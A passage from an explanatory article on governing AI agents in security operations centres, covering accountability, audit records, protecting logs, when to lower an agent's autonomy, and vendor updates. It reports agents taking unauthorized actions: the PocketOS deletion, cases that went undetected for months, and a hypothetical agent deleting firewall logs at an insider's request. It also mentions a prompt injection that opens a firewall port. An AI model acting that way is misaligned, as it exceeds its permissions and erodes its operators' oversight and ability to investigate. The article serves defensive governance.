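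Taken literally, that advice rules out many products now on sale, because editing a production firewall isn't a low-risk task. But the same document describes how to handle high-impact actions, with human approval and just-in-time credentials, so the agencies evidently expect some organizations to go beyond low-risk tasks. A team that does could treat each high-impact permission as an exception to the guidance and have a senior person sign it.

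NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency followed in October with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the attacker instructed them.

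That definition makes sense for studying how models behave, but a SOC that used it for its incident log would miss some incidents. The PocketOS deletion would probably count, but an agent opening a firewall port because of planted text would not. A SOC needs to record both, as well as wrong changes that broke no rule.

### An owner for each workflow

An agent can't be held accountable for its mistakes, so an organization has to decide which person will be. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that policies define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. Surace, a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, wants every agent to have a human owner, and someone to approve what it can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take.

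One owner per agent may not be enough in a SOC, where the same agent might delete phishing emails, isolate laptops and disable accounts. The head of email services can judge the harm from a lost message, but not from isolating a hospital's medication server. Naming an owner for each workflow leaves the decision to someone who understands what could break. The owner doesn't have to approve each action. An analyst might approve a single isolation, while the owner is accountable for the rules the analyst and the agent work under.

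Owners also need the authority to stop the workflow and must know how to do it. Many organizations seem unprepared. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, polled more than 3,400 professionals in 2026. According to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*, 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 32% named the board or executives. Executives may well be answerable in the end, but they are unlikely to know which permission to withdraw during an incident.

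The six agencies also recommend that organizations keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent not on it. Adding the owner's name to each entry would reveal workflows whose owner has left the company.

### A record from request to result

When an agent isolates the wrong laptop, investigators need to connect its request to the authority behind it and to what happened on the laptop. These entries are often in separate systems, so each needs the same request number. An invented record might look like this:

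| Entry | Example | What writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Agent T4, using model version 7.2, asks to isolate laptop L-218 for incident 5531 | Gateway |
| Authority | Rule 12 allows up to five laptops per incident; signed by the workflow's owner, expires March 31 | Approval system |
| Action | Isolation command accepted at 2:14 a.m. | The laptop's security software |
| Result | Laptop isolated at 2:15; an analyst released it at 8:40 after finding a false alarm | Security software and case system |

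The agent writes none of these entries. This fits TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, in which an executive at the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's account of itself as only a claim.

The logs also need protection. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs patches and has broad write access to files. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

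Companies also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered or confirmed months later. The Mitiga executive cites cases from 2026 in which AI companies' own agents took unauthorized actions. One went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm another. A company that keeps logs for 30 days would have lost the evidence in both cases, but the 12 months that PCI DSS requires would have been enough.

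### Expiry dates and reasons to lower autonomy

The rule that allows an agent to obtain new credentials can stay in force for years, even if each credential expires in minutes, so each grant of authority needs its own expiry date. The six agencies say agents must not change their own privileges, and may delegate authority only with approval, an expiry timer and a record of the whole chain of grants.

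A SOC could do the same with the permissions people give an agent. For example, permission to isolate five laptops per incident might end after 90 days unless the owner checks how many isolations were wrong and renews it. If the permission lapses during an attack, the agent should go back to asking for approval instead of losing the ability to isolate anything.

Some events can't wait for the expiry date. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents continuously, reducing their autonomy after failures, and automatically restricting their permissions when they behave unexpectedly. These triggers would suit a security agent:

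- it isolates a machine that has no connection to the incident
- the target's log shows a change for which there is no request
- a required check didn't run, but the action went ahead
- the workflow's owner leaves and nobody takes over
- the vendor changes the model, the tools or the default settings

The team has to decide beforehand what each trigger does. After one wrong isolation, the agent might need approval to isolate laptops but still be allowed to close duplicate alerts. A change that matches no request could mean that someone has stolen the agent's credentials, so the team should revoke them immediately. Only the owner should be able to restore the agent's autonomy, because the trigger would be pointless if the agent could restore its own permissions.

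### How many security teams have a policy

Few teams appear to have this much structure. In a survey of 536 security and IT professionals (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*), 41% said their organization used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy. Another 39% said use was informal, with no policy, and 13% wanted to use it but hadn't started.

These figures cover tasks such as analyzing logs and writing code, so they don't show how many companies let an agent change a firewall without a policy. Everyone in the sample also worked for an organization that was using AI or planning to. A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), looked specifically at SOCs and found that 36% of 444 respondents had made AI or machine learning a defined part of their SOC's operations, while 43% used it outside any defined workflow.

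Policies may also look stronger to senior leaders than to the staff who work under them. In Bromiley's survey, 50% of senior security leaders said they had a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. The leaders were a separate group of 57 people, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the companies surveyed. A simple way to test whether a policy has reached staff is to ask the night-shift analysts who owns the isolation workflow and how to stop it.

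### When a vendor changes the model or the default

Even if a customer sets careful rules for an agent, a vendor's update can change what the agent does. If a SOC vendor changed a default as Anthropic did with auto mode, actions that used to wait for an analyst could start running automatically. A new model could also behave differently under the same settings.

Many customers would be poorly placed to notice. Crowley found that the most common approach, at 38%, was to use vendors' AI products without customization. In Bromiley's survey, 69% of organizations ran AI-specific assessments of outside suppliers, but 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier. The two groups overlap, so Bromiley suspects that some assessments are only form-filling.

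If an update causes the agent to make a wrong change, the company running the agent usually answers first to its own customers and regulators. Under PCI DSS, for example, a company must record which requirements each service provider handles, but hiring a provider doesn't remove its own responsibility. Whether it can recover its losses from the vendor depends mostly on the contract and local law. The EU AI Act places more responsibility on the provider of a high-risk system, which must have the system reassessed after a substantial modification that the original assessment didn't foresee. A customer that makes such a modification can become responsible for the provider's duties.

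Responsibility for the mistake itself depends on what changed. A vendor that switches a customer from manual approval to automatic action without notice bears much of the blame, because it has removed a control the customer chose. If the vendor announced the change and the customer ignored it, the workflow's owner bears more of the blame. Responsibility is less clear when a new model picks the wrong server within limits the customer set. The vendor supplied the model that made the error, but the customer allowed the agent to isolate servers without approval. The PocketOS and Kiro disputes suggest that each side will blame the other.

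A customer can settle some of this in the contract. It could require the vendor to give notice of any change to the model or defaults, keep existing settings until the customer accepts new ones, and let the customer return to the previous version for a time. Vendors of hosted services may refuse to run old models for long, partly because old versions can have security flaws.

The customer also needs protection against changes the vendor doesn't announce. It can keep its most important limits at a gateway or the target system, where a new default in the agent's platform won't loosen them. It can also rerun a fixed set of past alerts every week and compare the agent's proposed actions with earlier ones. If the proposals change noticeably and the vendor hasn't announced an update, the owner can require approval again until somebody finds out why.
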